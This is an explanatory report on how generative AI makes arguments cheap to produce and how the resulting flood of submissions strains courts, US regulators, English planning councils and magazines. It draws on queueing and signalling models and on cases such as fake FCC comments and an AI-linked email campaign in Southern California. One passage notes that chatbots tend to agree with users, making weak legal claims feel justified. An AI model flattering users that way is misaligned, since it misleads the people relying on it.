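# Argument abundance and decision paralysis in AI-assisted institutions

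## What is argument abundance, and why does it matter to institutions?

Argument abundance is the condition in which anyone can produce a competent case for any position with almost no effort. Generative AI, software that writes fluent text on request, has brought many kinds of writing close to that condition since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The change matters most to public bodies that have to consider what people send them, such as courts, regulators and the councils that decide on new housing. The effort of writing used to keep the volume down without anyone having to set a limit. A body that loses this protection may fall into decision paralysis, in which it has more to consider than it can handle and so decides after a long delay or not at all.

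Clarkesworld, an online science fiction magazine, was one of the first places where the protection visibly failed. It pays 12 cents a word and ordinarily receives about 1,100 stories a month, according to *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024). *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (NPR Illinois, 2023) reported that by noon on 20 February 2023 it had received 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones, and that its editor, Neil Clarke, stopped taking new work that day. The people sending machine-written stories mostly wanted quick money. Influencers were recommending ChatGPT as a side hustle and sharing lists of magazines that paid. *A Concerning Trend* (Willison, 2023) relayed Clarke's impression that well-known magazines with permanently open submissions suffered much more than those with short reading windows or lower rates.

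The magazine reopened in mid-March 2023 and has stayed open, which a second queue made possible. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting the AI-generated ones that led to bans. An automated check, whose workings Clarke keeps secret, moves suspicious stories out of the queue his first readers work through, and he reads them all himself. The check does part of the job of an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Any such software has a false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written, and Clarke treats each suspicious story as a possible mistake. He has moved some back to the main queue and later published them. Clarke describes the check as a pressure valve. It saves no time overall and has added a good deal to his own workload. That work goes to stories he suspects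 of AI assistance. By his figures, these rose in 2025 by roughly 130 a month over the year before, as did total submissions, and none of them had a chance of reaching the second round.

Clarkesworld is an imperfect model for a court or a regulator. First, the machine-written stories were bad. Sheila Williams, who edits Asimov's Science Fiction, where monthly submissions had jumped from about 700 to 1,088, told Burke that every AI submission she had received was dreadful. Argument abundance means a large volume of competent work, which these editors did not face. Second, a magazine owes its submitters very little. Clarke could close submissions, ban people by the thousand, and reject a story on suspicion alone ("when uncertain we're happy to just reject them and move on"). A court or a regulator mostly may not do these things. It can exclude some filings through deadlines and rules about who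 may sue, but it generally has to consider the rest.

Other literary magazines escaped the wave because they charged a fee of around $3 or took submissions only by post. Obstacles like these are friction, meaning the money, time or effort needed to make a submission. Clarke rejected fees, partly because science fiction writers expect publishers to pay them rather than charge them. The journalist Jason Sanford told Burke that fees and postal rules also shut out writers in developing countries, on low incomes or with certain disabilities. Public bodies face the same choice with more at stake, because a person they shut out may lose a legal right.

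### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Flooding is a rise in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body receiving them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies the surges that AI causes and separates quantitative flooding (more submissions) from qualitative flooding (longer or more complex ones). This distinction matters because a cap on how many claims a person may file does little about a single claim that runs to hundreds of pages.

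AI can also vary the wording of submissions without changing their number or length. In a mass comment campaign, many people submit the same or nearly the same text as part of an organised effort. Staff can group ten thousand matching letters and answer them once. If every supporter asks a chatbot to reword the point, staff can no longer group the letters by matching text, and they have to read a long way into them to find out that nobody has made a new point. The different wording also makes the letters look more like ten thousand separate opinions, which they may not be.

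The quality of arguments may also improve. A tenant who would once have sent a court two angry paragraphs may now send the relevant clause of the lease and a dated list of repair requests. That could well save the judge time, but it could also take more time, because a weak claim is slower to reject when it is written in good legal prose. Whichever effect is larger, a better argument can give the decision-maker something useful that a reworded letter can't.

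People often cite evidence for one of these changes as evidence for another. For example, a court's caseload can double without the claims getting any better. Similarly, a detector might find AI text in a third of the comments on a regulation even if the total number of comments hasn't grown.

Who is behind a text is a separate question. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that the rich and powerful have long hired writers to make their ideas persuasive, and they think it is good that AI offers everyone else the same help. They object to astroturfing, in which a lobbyist writes many letters and passes them off as the opinions of separate individuals. They judge these uses of AI by whether they spread power, as when a citizen gets help describing her own experience to a legislator, or concentrate it, as when a company misrepresents the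 public.

An institution would struggle to apply that test, since it can seldom tell from a letter how powerful the sender is. It can sometimes check whether the named person exists and agreed to send the text. By that standard, a large company that files one AI-drafted comment under its own name is an honest advocate, while a neighbourhood group that invents forty residents is dishonest. Some cases fall in between, such as a campaign website that composes a different letter for each real supporter who clicks a button. Senders who are honest about their identity can still strain an institution. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of vexatious litigants, who file large numbers of meritless claims. They have a right to file each one, but together they can overwhelm a court.

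### What three institutions must do with what they receive

US federal agencies make many of their binding regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. The governing statute, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), gives interested persons the chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". It requires the agency to consider the relevant material and attach a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The statute sets no length for the comment period, but an executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Agency staff, sometimes with contractors, read the comments and do not count them as votes. The Federal Register's guide *New Submit a Formal Comment Feature* (2014) explains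 that agencies look for new issues and respond to substantive comments, often grouped by concern. A comment may persuade the agency to invite another round of comments or to drop the proposal. If the agency passes over a significant comment, an opponent can sue, and a court may strike the rule down or send it back to the agency.

A civil lawsuit in a US federal court begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claims. The defendant ordinarily has 21 days after formal delivery to answer or to ask the judge to dismiss the case, and a defendant who does nothing can lose by default. The two sides then exchange evidence and file motions, or requests for a ruling. The court's record lists each motion, response and order as a docket entry. The opposing side has to read and answer each serious motion or risk losing it, and usually pays a lawyer by the hour to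 do so. The judge, with a few law clerks, has to read the motion and rule on it. Judges also read the papers of a pro se litigant, a person who goes to court without a lawyer, more generously than a lawyer's, looking for a valid claim beneath clumsy drafting. If the judge falls behind, the case mostly waits. Judges face some public pressure to keep up, because the federal courts publish a report twice a year that lists each judge's motions pending for more than six months. A judge who rules but ignores an important argument risks reversal on appeal.

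In England, a developer applies for permission to build from the local planning authority, usually the council. The council publicises the application and normally gives the public at least 21 days to comment. A planning officer summarises the comments in a report and either decides the application under delegated powers or recommends a decision to a committee of councillors. Only planning matters such as traffic or loss of daylight count, so an objection about falling house prices carries no weight however many people make it. The council generally has eight weeks to decide on a small scheme and thirteen on a major one. If it runs late without the developer's agreement, the developer may appeal to the national Planning Inspectorate, which can then decide the application instead of the council. If the council grants permission in time but overlooks a relevant objection, an objector can ask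 the High Court to quash the permission. Councils also consult the public on the local plan, which sets out where building may go, and an independent inspector considers the comments on the final draft.

Delay therefore affects these bodies differently. An English council that falls behind can lose the power to decide, while a US agency or court usually keeps that power and makes everyone wait. If any of them rushes, a reviewing court may find that it missed something.

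### Three views of where this leads

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make the bleakest forecast. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", among which they include the rule of law, universities and the press. Their argument rests mainly on affordances, the properties of a tool that encourage some uses and discourage others, rather than on misuse. They argue that AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, and that expertise suffers as a result. Staff lose practice and standing when the AI is right, and someone has to find and repair the mistake when it is wrong. They also argue that AI encourages people to automate choices, which removes chances to object or reconsider, and that it isolates people from the colleagues and neighbours with whom they would have had to work things out.

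Hartzog and Silbey write almost entirely about AI inside institutions, not about a public that sends them too much. They imagine, for instance, a judge who relies on software to set a prison sentence and cannot explain how it reached the number. They say little about what the public sends, noting only that AI can help people churn out grievances, but that resolving those grievances takes people who trust one another enough to cooperate. Their argument still bears directly on flooding, because an overloaded institution is likely to adopt the kind of system they warn about, as a regulator would if it had AI read a million comments.

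The legal scholar Andrew Perlman asks "relative to what?" in a response whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, when real ones are often much worse. The objection has force here, because a comment process in which mainly trade associations could afford to write good comments already fell short of open deliberation. But it weakens the case for the phrase "death sentence" more than the case for the mechanism, since a court that was already slow and opaque can still become worse.

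Schneier and Sanders expect an arms race in which senders use AI to write and receivers use AI to sort. They list harms such as clogged courts and fraudulent research papers, but also gains, such as scientists no longer having to pay for help with English and citizens being able to put a case to a legislator as fluently as a lobbyist can. They doubt that editors or software can keep telling human writing from machine writing, so they would rather see institutions adopt AI tools that help them cope while limiting fraud. In a companion essay, *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), they add that AI companies profit from such races whichever side is ahead. Schneier and Sanders give examples from many fields but do not measure the harms or the gains, and they say there is no simple way to tell which will be larger.

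Schmitz and colleagues are less worried, concluding from 84 reported surges in demand for government services that flooding is probably widespread already but does not look like a severe operational risk. Governments have met earlier surges with fees, identity checks and limits on access, which mostly worked but kept out poorer and less digitally confident people. The conclusion covers only operational risk, and a service can clear its queue and still make bad decisions. The researchers also acknowledge that their method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused.

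These authors have not settled the matter, and to some extent they are applying different standards rather than disagreeing. If a council cleared its backlog with an AI reader, Schmitz and colleagues might count it as a success, while Hartzog and Silbey might count it as an institution harmed by AI. Choosing between these views would require evidence on whether decisions now take longer, and whether they turn out worse, than when writing took more effort.

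## Why could cheaper arguments make decisions worse, and when would they make them better?

Economists developed most of the relevant theory decades before ChatGPT, in work on welfare offices, job markets and courtrooms. The theory starts with a person deciding whether to write up a grievance.

### Deciding whether to submit

In the standard model, a person makes a submission when her chance of success, multiplied by what she would gain, exceeds the cost of submitting. Schmitz and colleagues rely on this model. They concede that individuals rarely calculate so neatly, since stigma and dread of forms also matter, but they think the model often describes a whole population well. They cite Boston, where residents filed 33% more reports after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

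Suppose 1,000 tenants could each take a complaint to a housing tribunal. Two hundred have strong claims, with a 60% chance of winning, and 800 have weak ones, with a 5% chance. In each group, half the tenants stand to win $5,000 and half $1,000. Preparing a claim used to cost $1,000 in time and paid help, and AI cuts that to $100.

| Claim | Tenants | Expected gain | Files at a cost of $1,000? | Files at a cost of $100? |
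|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for $5,000 | 100 | $3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Strong, for $1,000 | 100 | $600 | No | Yes |
| Weak, for $5,000 | 400 | $250 | No | Yes |
| Weak, for $1,000 | 400 | $50 | No | No |

The tribunal receives 100 strong claims at the old cost and 600 claims at the new one. Of the 500 extra claims, 100 come from tenants with a good case over a small sum, whom the old cost kept out, and 400 are weak. The number of tenants who win rises from 60 to 140, while the share of claims that succeed falls from 60% to 23%. Someone who cares about access to justice will rightly point to the increase in wins, and a tribunal manager will rightly point to the lower success rate.

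The outcome depends heavily on how far the cost falls. If it had stopped at $400, tenants would have filed every strong claim and no weak ones. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, note that a US federal court charges $405 to file a case, and free drafting doesn't remove that fee. The outcome also depends on what the tenant believes her chances are. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people representing themselves in federal court, suggests that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users may make a weak case feel justified. If a chatbot persuades a tenant with a weak $1,000 claim that she has a one in four chance of winning, she expects $250 on average and files.

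Some of the evidence from the courts fits the model. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases grew in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a well-organised account of the facts. They found essentially no growth in patent or securities cases, where writing was never the main obstacle. The evidence on weak claims is less clear. Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of self-represented cases, judging by how they ended, but *The New Pro Se* reports that judges dismissed complaints that looked AI-written more often than others. Both could be true if people with weak cases are quicker to use a chatbot.

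The tenant's calculation also leaves out the hours that her claim takes from the tribunal and the landlord. While the tribunal has time to spare, her claim does little harm to anyone else in the queue.

### When the spare time runs out

In the simplest model of a queue, one official takes cases in order. Cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take. The average time from arrival to decision is then 1/(capacity − arrivals).

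If an official can decide 100 cases a week and receives 80, each case takes a quarter of a working day on average, including the wait. If arrivals rise 19%, to 95 a week, the average quadruples to a full working day. At 99 arrivals it is a week. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit. With 110 arrivals a week, 520 undecided cases pile up in a year, which is more than five weeks' work.

The jump happens because officials have less spare time to catch up. An official with a fifth of her time free can clear the backlog from a bad week before the next one comes, but she mostly can't if only a twentieth is free.

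Longer submissions cause the same delays as more submissions. If arrivals stay at 80 a week but each case takes about 18% longer to read, capacity drops to 85 a week and the average wait is again four times what it was. A tribunal could therefore slow down badly in a year with no change in its caseload statistics.

How much this matters depends on how much spare capacity public bodies have, and many seem to have little. Schmitz and colleagues say that many government services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or a legal duty to keep overheads low. Adding capacity can also be hard. Shah and Levy observe that a magazine can hire more editors, but only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships.

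Real backlogs eventually stop growing because someone funds more staff, people give up, or officials spend less time on each case. Spending less time on each case makes decisions less accurate, which is easy to miss because waiting times look fine. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models this for academic journals, which ask other researchers to judge each paper. In the model, a moderate increase in reviewers' random error lowers the quality of accepted papers by 14%, and doubling that error lowers it by 22%. At a journal that accepts one paper in ten, most of the extra mistakes involve borderline papers.

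Careless review may also attract more submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers, accuracy falls, and the lower accuracy encourages still more people to submit. In the tenant example, suppose the overworked tribunal starts to let through 12% of weak claims instead of 5%. The 400 tenants with weak $1,000 claims had not filed because they expected to gain only $50, less than the $100 cost. Now they expect $120, so they file too, and the tribunal's caseload rises from 600 claims to 1,000.

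A little evidence from journals suggests that the decline in accuracy is real. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports Knight's estimate, from a sample of 18,787 submissions, that the link between a paper's acceptance and its later citations has weakened. Yearly growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% after it. Overloaded reviewers could plausibly explain the weaker link, but AI could also have changed which papers people cite.

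### What the effort used to show

Suppose a resident spends three evenings writing to the council about a road scheme. Even before the planning officer reads the letter, its length and care suggest that the resident feels strongly about the scheme and probably knows the road. Economists call this a signal, an action that is informative because someone who cared less or knew less would not have bothered.

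Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, showed that an institution might even want to impose trouble of this kind. They wrote about welfare benefits, where officials can't fully observe who needs help, and called a burden that does nobody any direct good an ordeal. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of welfare from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from anyone who goes through it keeps the second applicant away, while the first still applies and gains 89 overall. Ordeals work even better when they hurt the wrong applicants more than the right ones. For instance, a public insurer that pays for treatment only in hospital deters people who are not very ill, while most of the seriously ill would want to be in hospital anyway.

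Having to write was an ordeal that nobody designed. AI reduces its cost from 11 units to perhaps 1, and then both applicants apply.

The effort of making an argument was not a very good way to screen claims to begin with, though. It was a heavier burden for people with poor English or two jobs than for lawyers, which has nothing to do with who is right. It also sorted people by how much they stood to gain. A developer with $10 million riding on a planning permission will pay for a great deal of writing, however bad the scheme, while the tenants with strong claims for $1,000 did not pursue them. Sorting by gain makes more sense in a benefits office, where the person who gains most is often the person who should get the money, than in a dispute, where the size of the gain is little guide to who ought to win.

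The delay that replaces the effort of making an argument may be worse at deterring weak claims. Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, names waiting time as the most common ordeal in health care, and a flooded tribunal makes everyone wait. A tenant without heating suffers far more from a six-month delay than a tenant with a speculative claim about a scratched worktop. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted ordeals to fall harder on people who shouldn't be there, but this delay falls harder on people with urgent, legitimate claims.

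#### The evidence from job applications

The best measurement of a written signal losing its value comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records on about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications, and divides them into those posted before and after ChatGPT's release. A language model scored about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine questions. Five of these asked how well the worker had tailored the proposal to the job. Those five counted double, and near-copies of the same worker's other proposals got no credit on them. The site's click records showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

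Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was a useful signal to employers. Workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers seem to have known this, since a proposal one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being chosen by the same amount as a $26 price cut, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250.

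By the spring of 2024 that figure had dropped to about $15. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. A good proposal no longer predicted a successful job. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 17 of them, up from 12.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written signal entirely. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total economic value of the market fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained very slightly because wages fell by 5%. In the actual 2024 data, writing still had some value as a signal, so its weakening probably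 changed who was hired by less than in the simulation.

How much this applies to public bodies depends on what they use the writing for. An employer uses a cover letter only to judge the applicant. A judge needs the argument itself, and a good argument is just as good if a machine wrote it. A legislator who reads a long personal letter as a sign of strong feeling is closer to the employer, and so has more to lose than the judge when machines can write such letters.

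A judge may still be worse off if people put their effort into the wrong part of a document. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models researchers who divide their effort between how a paper reads and what it contains. When polish takes less effort, they produce more of it, and if polish and substance compete for the same resources, they also do less substantive work. In the model, this happens even at a journal whose editors can tell polish from substance. *The New Pro Se* describes a similar pattern in court, where complaints that looked AI-written had more legal citations than the others and did worse. US federal judges mainly consider whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and the study suggests that chatbots are better at writing fluent legal prose than at telling one person's story in detail.

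A signal works only if the sender gives something up, but that doesn't have to be effort. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) assumes that authors know which of their papers are best. If a journal lets each author submit only three papers a year, a weak paper takes the place of a better one, so authors do the sorting themselves. A quota does little to limit length, however, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that it pushes people who use AI to put more into each submission. It would also do little when a tenant has only one claim to bring.

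### The case for more argument

More submissions have so far meant more work and weaker signals. But courts in many countries depend on each side arguing as hard as it can, and there are good theoretical reasons for this.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why a decision-maker might prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out and extends their reasoning. The decision-maker can't prove how hard an investigator looked or what she found, so he can tie her reward only to his final decision. If she finds strong evidence both for and against a change, the two cancel out and he leaves things as they are. He would have done the same if she had found nothing, so her reward is the same.

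Suppose a search on either side has a 50% chance of turning up evidence, and the investigator gets a bonus if the decision-maker changes course. If she searches on one side only, she earns the bonus half the time. If she searches on both, she earns it only when she finds evidence on exactly one side, which also happens half the time. The second search doesn't improve her chance of a bonus, so she skips it. Two advocates solve the problem. Each is paid only if the decision goes her way, and she can't win without evidence, so she has a reason to search. She wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. If a search costs her $1,000, a $4,000 prize is just enough to make it worthwhile. Litigants don't need a prize from the court because they already gain from winning the case.

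Milgrom and Roberts (1986) looked at parties who already have the information and may prefer to hide it. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues summarise it, a party can keep quiet but can't falsify anything. A judge who understands the parties' motives can learn from their silence. If a landlord has an inspection report and doesn't produce it, the report probably helps the tenant. A naive judge knows only what the parties tell her, so she gains from hearing parties with opposite interests, because one of them is likely to want each fact to come out.

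In these models, making arguments easier to produce improves decisions wherever one side used to have no advocate. If AI helps a tenant find a lease clause that the landlord's lawyer didn't mention, the tribunal learns a fact it would otherwise have missed. Opponents also do some of the decision-maker's checking, because each has a reason to find the other's mistakes, and AI makes those mistakes easier to find.

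The models also make assumptions that are easy to overlook when there isn't much to read. One is that nobody can fake evidence. In practice people do, though the chance that someone will check discourages it. A judge with an afternoon for one case can look up the citations, but if she has only twenty minutes, a false citation may work as well as a real one unless the other side catches it.

Another assumption is that the decision-maker takes in whatever the parties show her. Beniers and colleagues assume that evidence is plain to see once an agent has found it, and Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge benefits from a fact once she receives it. But a judge who receives a 900-page bundle may not read all of it. A landlord could hand over the damaging inspection report on page 640 and be fairly confident that nobody would read it. The judge also can't draw conclusions from what a party seems to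 have left out, because it might be in the pages she hasn't read.

Dewatripont and Tirole's model makes a third assumption, that an advocate whose side has no real case finds nothing, however hard she looks. The judge therefore learns a great deal when she turns up empty-handed. This assumption fails even when the judge has plenty of time, because a chatbot can give any advocate something to argue. AI has made arguments much easier to produce, but facts that someone has to go out and collect, such as traffic counts or damp readings, are still about as hard to get as before. A judge can still learn from an advocate's lack of evidence by giving weight to evidence and very little to eloquence. Experiments on how people judge debates can test whether people are able to do this when both sides argue well.

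Advocates can also take turns, as they mostly do in court. Beniers and colleagues show that when advocates all search at once, one may give up as soon as her opponent finds something, unless the decision-maker pays her extra to continue. If they take turns, he can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found, which saves him money, but he either waits longer or ends up with less information. Easier drafting doesn't remove the wait, because somebody still has to read each round before the next one can start.

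The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a talk published in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). If attention is scarce, a new submission helps only if it is more useful than whatever the official would have read instead. A regulator with 40 hours for 80 comments can give each one half an hour. Another 80 comments that are each worth reading, but mostly repeat the first 80, would cut that to fifteen minutes, and the one comment with an original engineering study might have needed the full half hour.

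### Why nobody holds back

Even if everyone would be better off with fewer pages, neither side gains by being the first to file less. In a hypothetical dispute over $10,000, a claimant and a defendant each have a 50% chance of winning if they put in equal effort. If only one side files an extra round of motions, at a cost of $1,000, its chance rises to 70%. The table shows what each side can expect to end up with after paying for its filings.

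| | Defendant files little | Defendant files more |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimant files little** | Claimant $5,000, defendant $5,000 | Claimant $3,000, defendant $6,000 |
| **Claimant files more** | Claimant $6,000, defendant $3,000 | Claimant $4,000, defendant $4,000 |

The claimant and the defendant are each $1,000 better off filing more, whatever the other does. So both file more, their efforts cancel out, and each ends up with $4,000 instead of $5,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each make the sensible choice do worse than if both had held back.

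The old cost of writing may have kept both sides from filing an extra round. If that round costs $3,000, filing it leaves a side $1,000 worse off whatever its opponent does, so neither files. Cheaper drafting therefore makes both parties poorer in this example. If the cost keeps falling, they get most of that money back, and at $50 a round each side ends up with $4,950. By then the loss falls mainly on the judge, who has to read two extra rounds of motions, and on everybody waiting behind this case.

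The table probably understates the problem in one way, since some litigants file precisely because answering is expensive for the other side. *LegalSim* (2025), which simulates court proceedings with AI agents as the parties, starts from the fact that litigants already exploit timing and impose costs on each other. It warns that software could search court procedure for such tactics faster and more persistently than any lawyer. The table overstates the problem in another way, because it treats filings as only tilting a coin toss and leaves out any chance that they help the judge get the answer right. Extra motions may be worth $2,000 if they bring out evidence that settles who is telling the truth. Shah and Levy's data on self-represented cases suggests that motions and responses from both sides are already building up in US federal courts, but a count of filings can't show whether they are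 waste or useful work.

A consultation with many participants has a similar problem. Suppose an agency has 100 hours to read comments from 100 groups and spends the same time on every letter. If one group sends two letters while the others send one, it gets almost two hours, and each of the others loses less than a minute. If every group sends two, the agency has half an hour for each of the 200 letters, so each group still gets one hour. A group that then returned to one letter would get only about half an hour. The agency could remove the incentive to send extra letters by giving each group an hour however many it sends, but it would have to know which letters come from the same group.

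## Has AI flooded public comment on regulations?

AI has turned up in a few public comment periods in the United States, but nobody has shown a general flood. The best-known recent cases concern a federal tax regulation, an air-quality vote in Southern California and a tax bill in Washington State. In the last two, it isn't clear that AI wrote anything. How much trouble a flood could cause depends on what an agency owes commenters, and courts have imposed substantial obligations on agencies in federal rulemaking.

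### What an agency has to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies to consider relevant comments but does not mention replying to them. Courts added a duty to respond to significant points. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court reasoned that a chance to comment means little without such a duty, and the Supreme Court treated the duty as settled law in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Roughly, a comment is significant if it bears on the decision and agreeing with it would require the agency to change the rule. The agency may reject a significant comment, but it has to explain why.

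An agency can lose in court over a fairly small omission, as in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written a plan to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts from 23 states into others. It based the limits on which pollution controls were cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters warned that EPA would have to redo this analysis if some states dropped out, and court orders then removed about half of them. Under EPA's final rule, the plan would continue in whichever states remained. The Supreme Court found, 5–4, that EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits would still make sense with fewer states, and it suspended the plan while the lawsuit continued. The four dissenters doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough for EPA to have to answer it.

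An agency can also lose in court decades later because it left a comment unanswered. In *Hewitt v. Commissioner* (2021), an appeals court rejected the government's reading of a 1986 tax regulation on land conservation because the Treasury had not answered a point from one preservation group. Less than three months later, a different appeals court found the Treasury's explanation for the same regulation good enough.

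The duty has limits. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the Supreme Court criticized people who hint obscurely at an issue and later complain that the agency ignored it. An agency may pass over a vague or irrelevant comment. But someone has to read each comment to find that out, so a large volume of comments is a burden even for an agency that doesn't count them as votes.

Agencies seem to be under growing pressure to answer comments carefully. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that taxpayers have challenged more tax regulations in court over the past ten years. According to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), some of these taxpayers argued that the IRS had not dealt with comments properly, and officials now add explanations to new regulations to show that they have. GAO also heard concerns that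 some people comment to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit rather than to improve the rule. A company with that aim has good reason to put every conceivable objection into one long comment, and AI makes such a comment quick to write.

### Why rewording costs so much

Agencies have coped with mass comment campaigns for years, mostly by finding copied letters. A common method breaks each letter into short, overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two letters share. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash, a fast version of this method, to group near-copies in a collection of 42.3 million federal comments.

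Suppose a campaign letter has 200 words and the software compares runs of five consecutive words. The letter contains 196 such runs. A supporter who changes one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions still share 191 of their 201 distinct runs, or 95%, so staff can safely treat the second as a copy. If a chatbot instead changes every fifth word, no run survives, and the software finds nothing in common between the two letters even though they make the same point.

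Reading 10,000 reworded letters at two minutes each would take one person about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The agency can still answer them all in a single paragraph, so nearly all the extra work is reading. Software that groups letters by meaning could reduce that work, but staff might then miss a letter that contains a new point.

### The flood that came before ChatGPT

The largest flood of public comments on record was produced without generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that sent about 8.5 million comments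 in the names of real people, using contractors who were supposed to obtain each person's consent but mostly fabricated it. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal had used simple software to send about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Spangher and colleagues report collecting 25 million comments from 44 agencies over ten years, and well over half of them come from this one docket (the public file for a rulemaking). Because one pre-AI campaign dominates the total, it would be hard to show a rise due to AI in it.

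The FCC repealed the rules that December. It had still found substantive comments among the submissions and, unusually, cited some of them individually in its decision. The political scientist Cassandra Handan-Nader later found about 1,200 matches between comments and the FCC's replies. Much of the remaining text was repetitive enough to group and set aside. Someone running the same campaign today could use AI to word every fake comment differently.

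### The IRS and 44,821 comments

The clearest sign of AI in a federal rulemaking comes from the IRS. In August 2023 it proposed a rule on transactions in digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, and received 44,821 comments. Most tax regulations attract hardly any. Among ten proposed regulations that GAO picked at random, the median drew about 14 comments. One of the ten, a 2017 regulation on religious exemptions from health coverage rules, drew 11,050, so a large number of comments doesn't by itself point to AI.

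Some commenters on the digital-asset rule wrote that they had used AI. Others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions, which would make their own concerns harder to hear. IRS officials said that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work involved, because it words each person's comment differently. But they had no way to identify comments written with AI, so these could be a small fraction of the 44,821 or most of them.

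The IRS has software that finds near-duplicate comments, and used it here. Officials have used it for only about five proposed regulations, because they must first upload the comments and set up accounts, and they sometimes find it quicker to sort them by hand. They also told GAO that every unique comment needs consideration, whether or not AI wrote it.

Officials said that the volume of comments had not substantially changed their timetable for the rule and that they had enough staff at the time. They issued the final regulation in two parts, in July and December 2024. Their account is plausible. At two minutes a comment, one person would need about 37 weeks to read them all, but ten people would need less than four, a small part of a rulemaking that lasts over a year. A second proposal, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, attracted 29,989 comments after interest groups handed out templates,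 and officials said the same about its timetable.

The evidence for this is the officials' own account. GAO did not report how many hours the comments took, or whether the agency answered them less carefully than it would have answered a few hundred. It still recommended a policy on mass and AI-assisted comments. The Treasury disagreed, saying that it has extensive experience with mass comments and deliberately keeps its guidelines flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual gives no specific guidance on the subject.

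### The Southern California emails

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising sales targets for zero-emission models and pay fees on the gas ones they sold. The agency had spent nearly two years on the rules and expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

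A California air agency that usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item got more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote. A Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, and he did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

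Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to find out whether the senders were real, and heard back from five. Two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing about the letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since someone whose name has been misused may be more likely to reply. The agency drew no definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

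Staff also found that several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. These are signs of careless automation and perhaps of impersonation, but both were possible long before ChatGPT.

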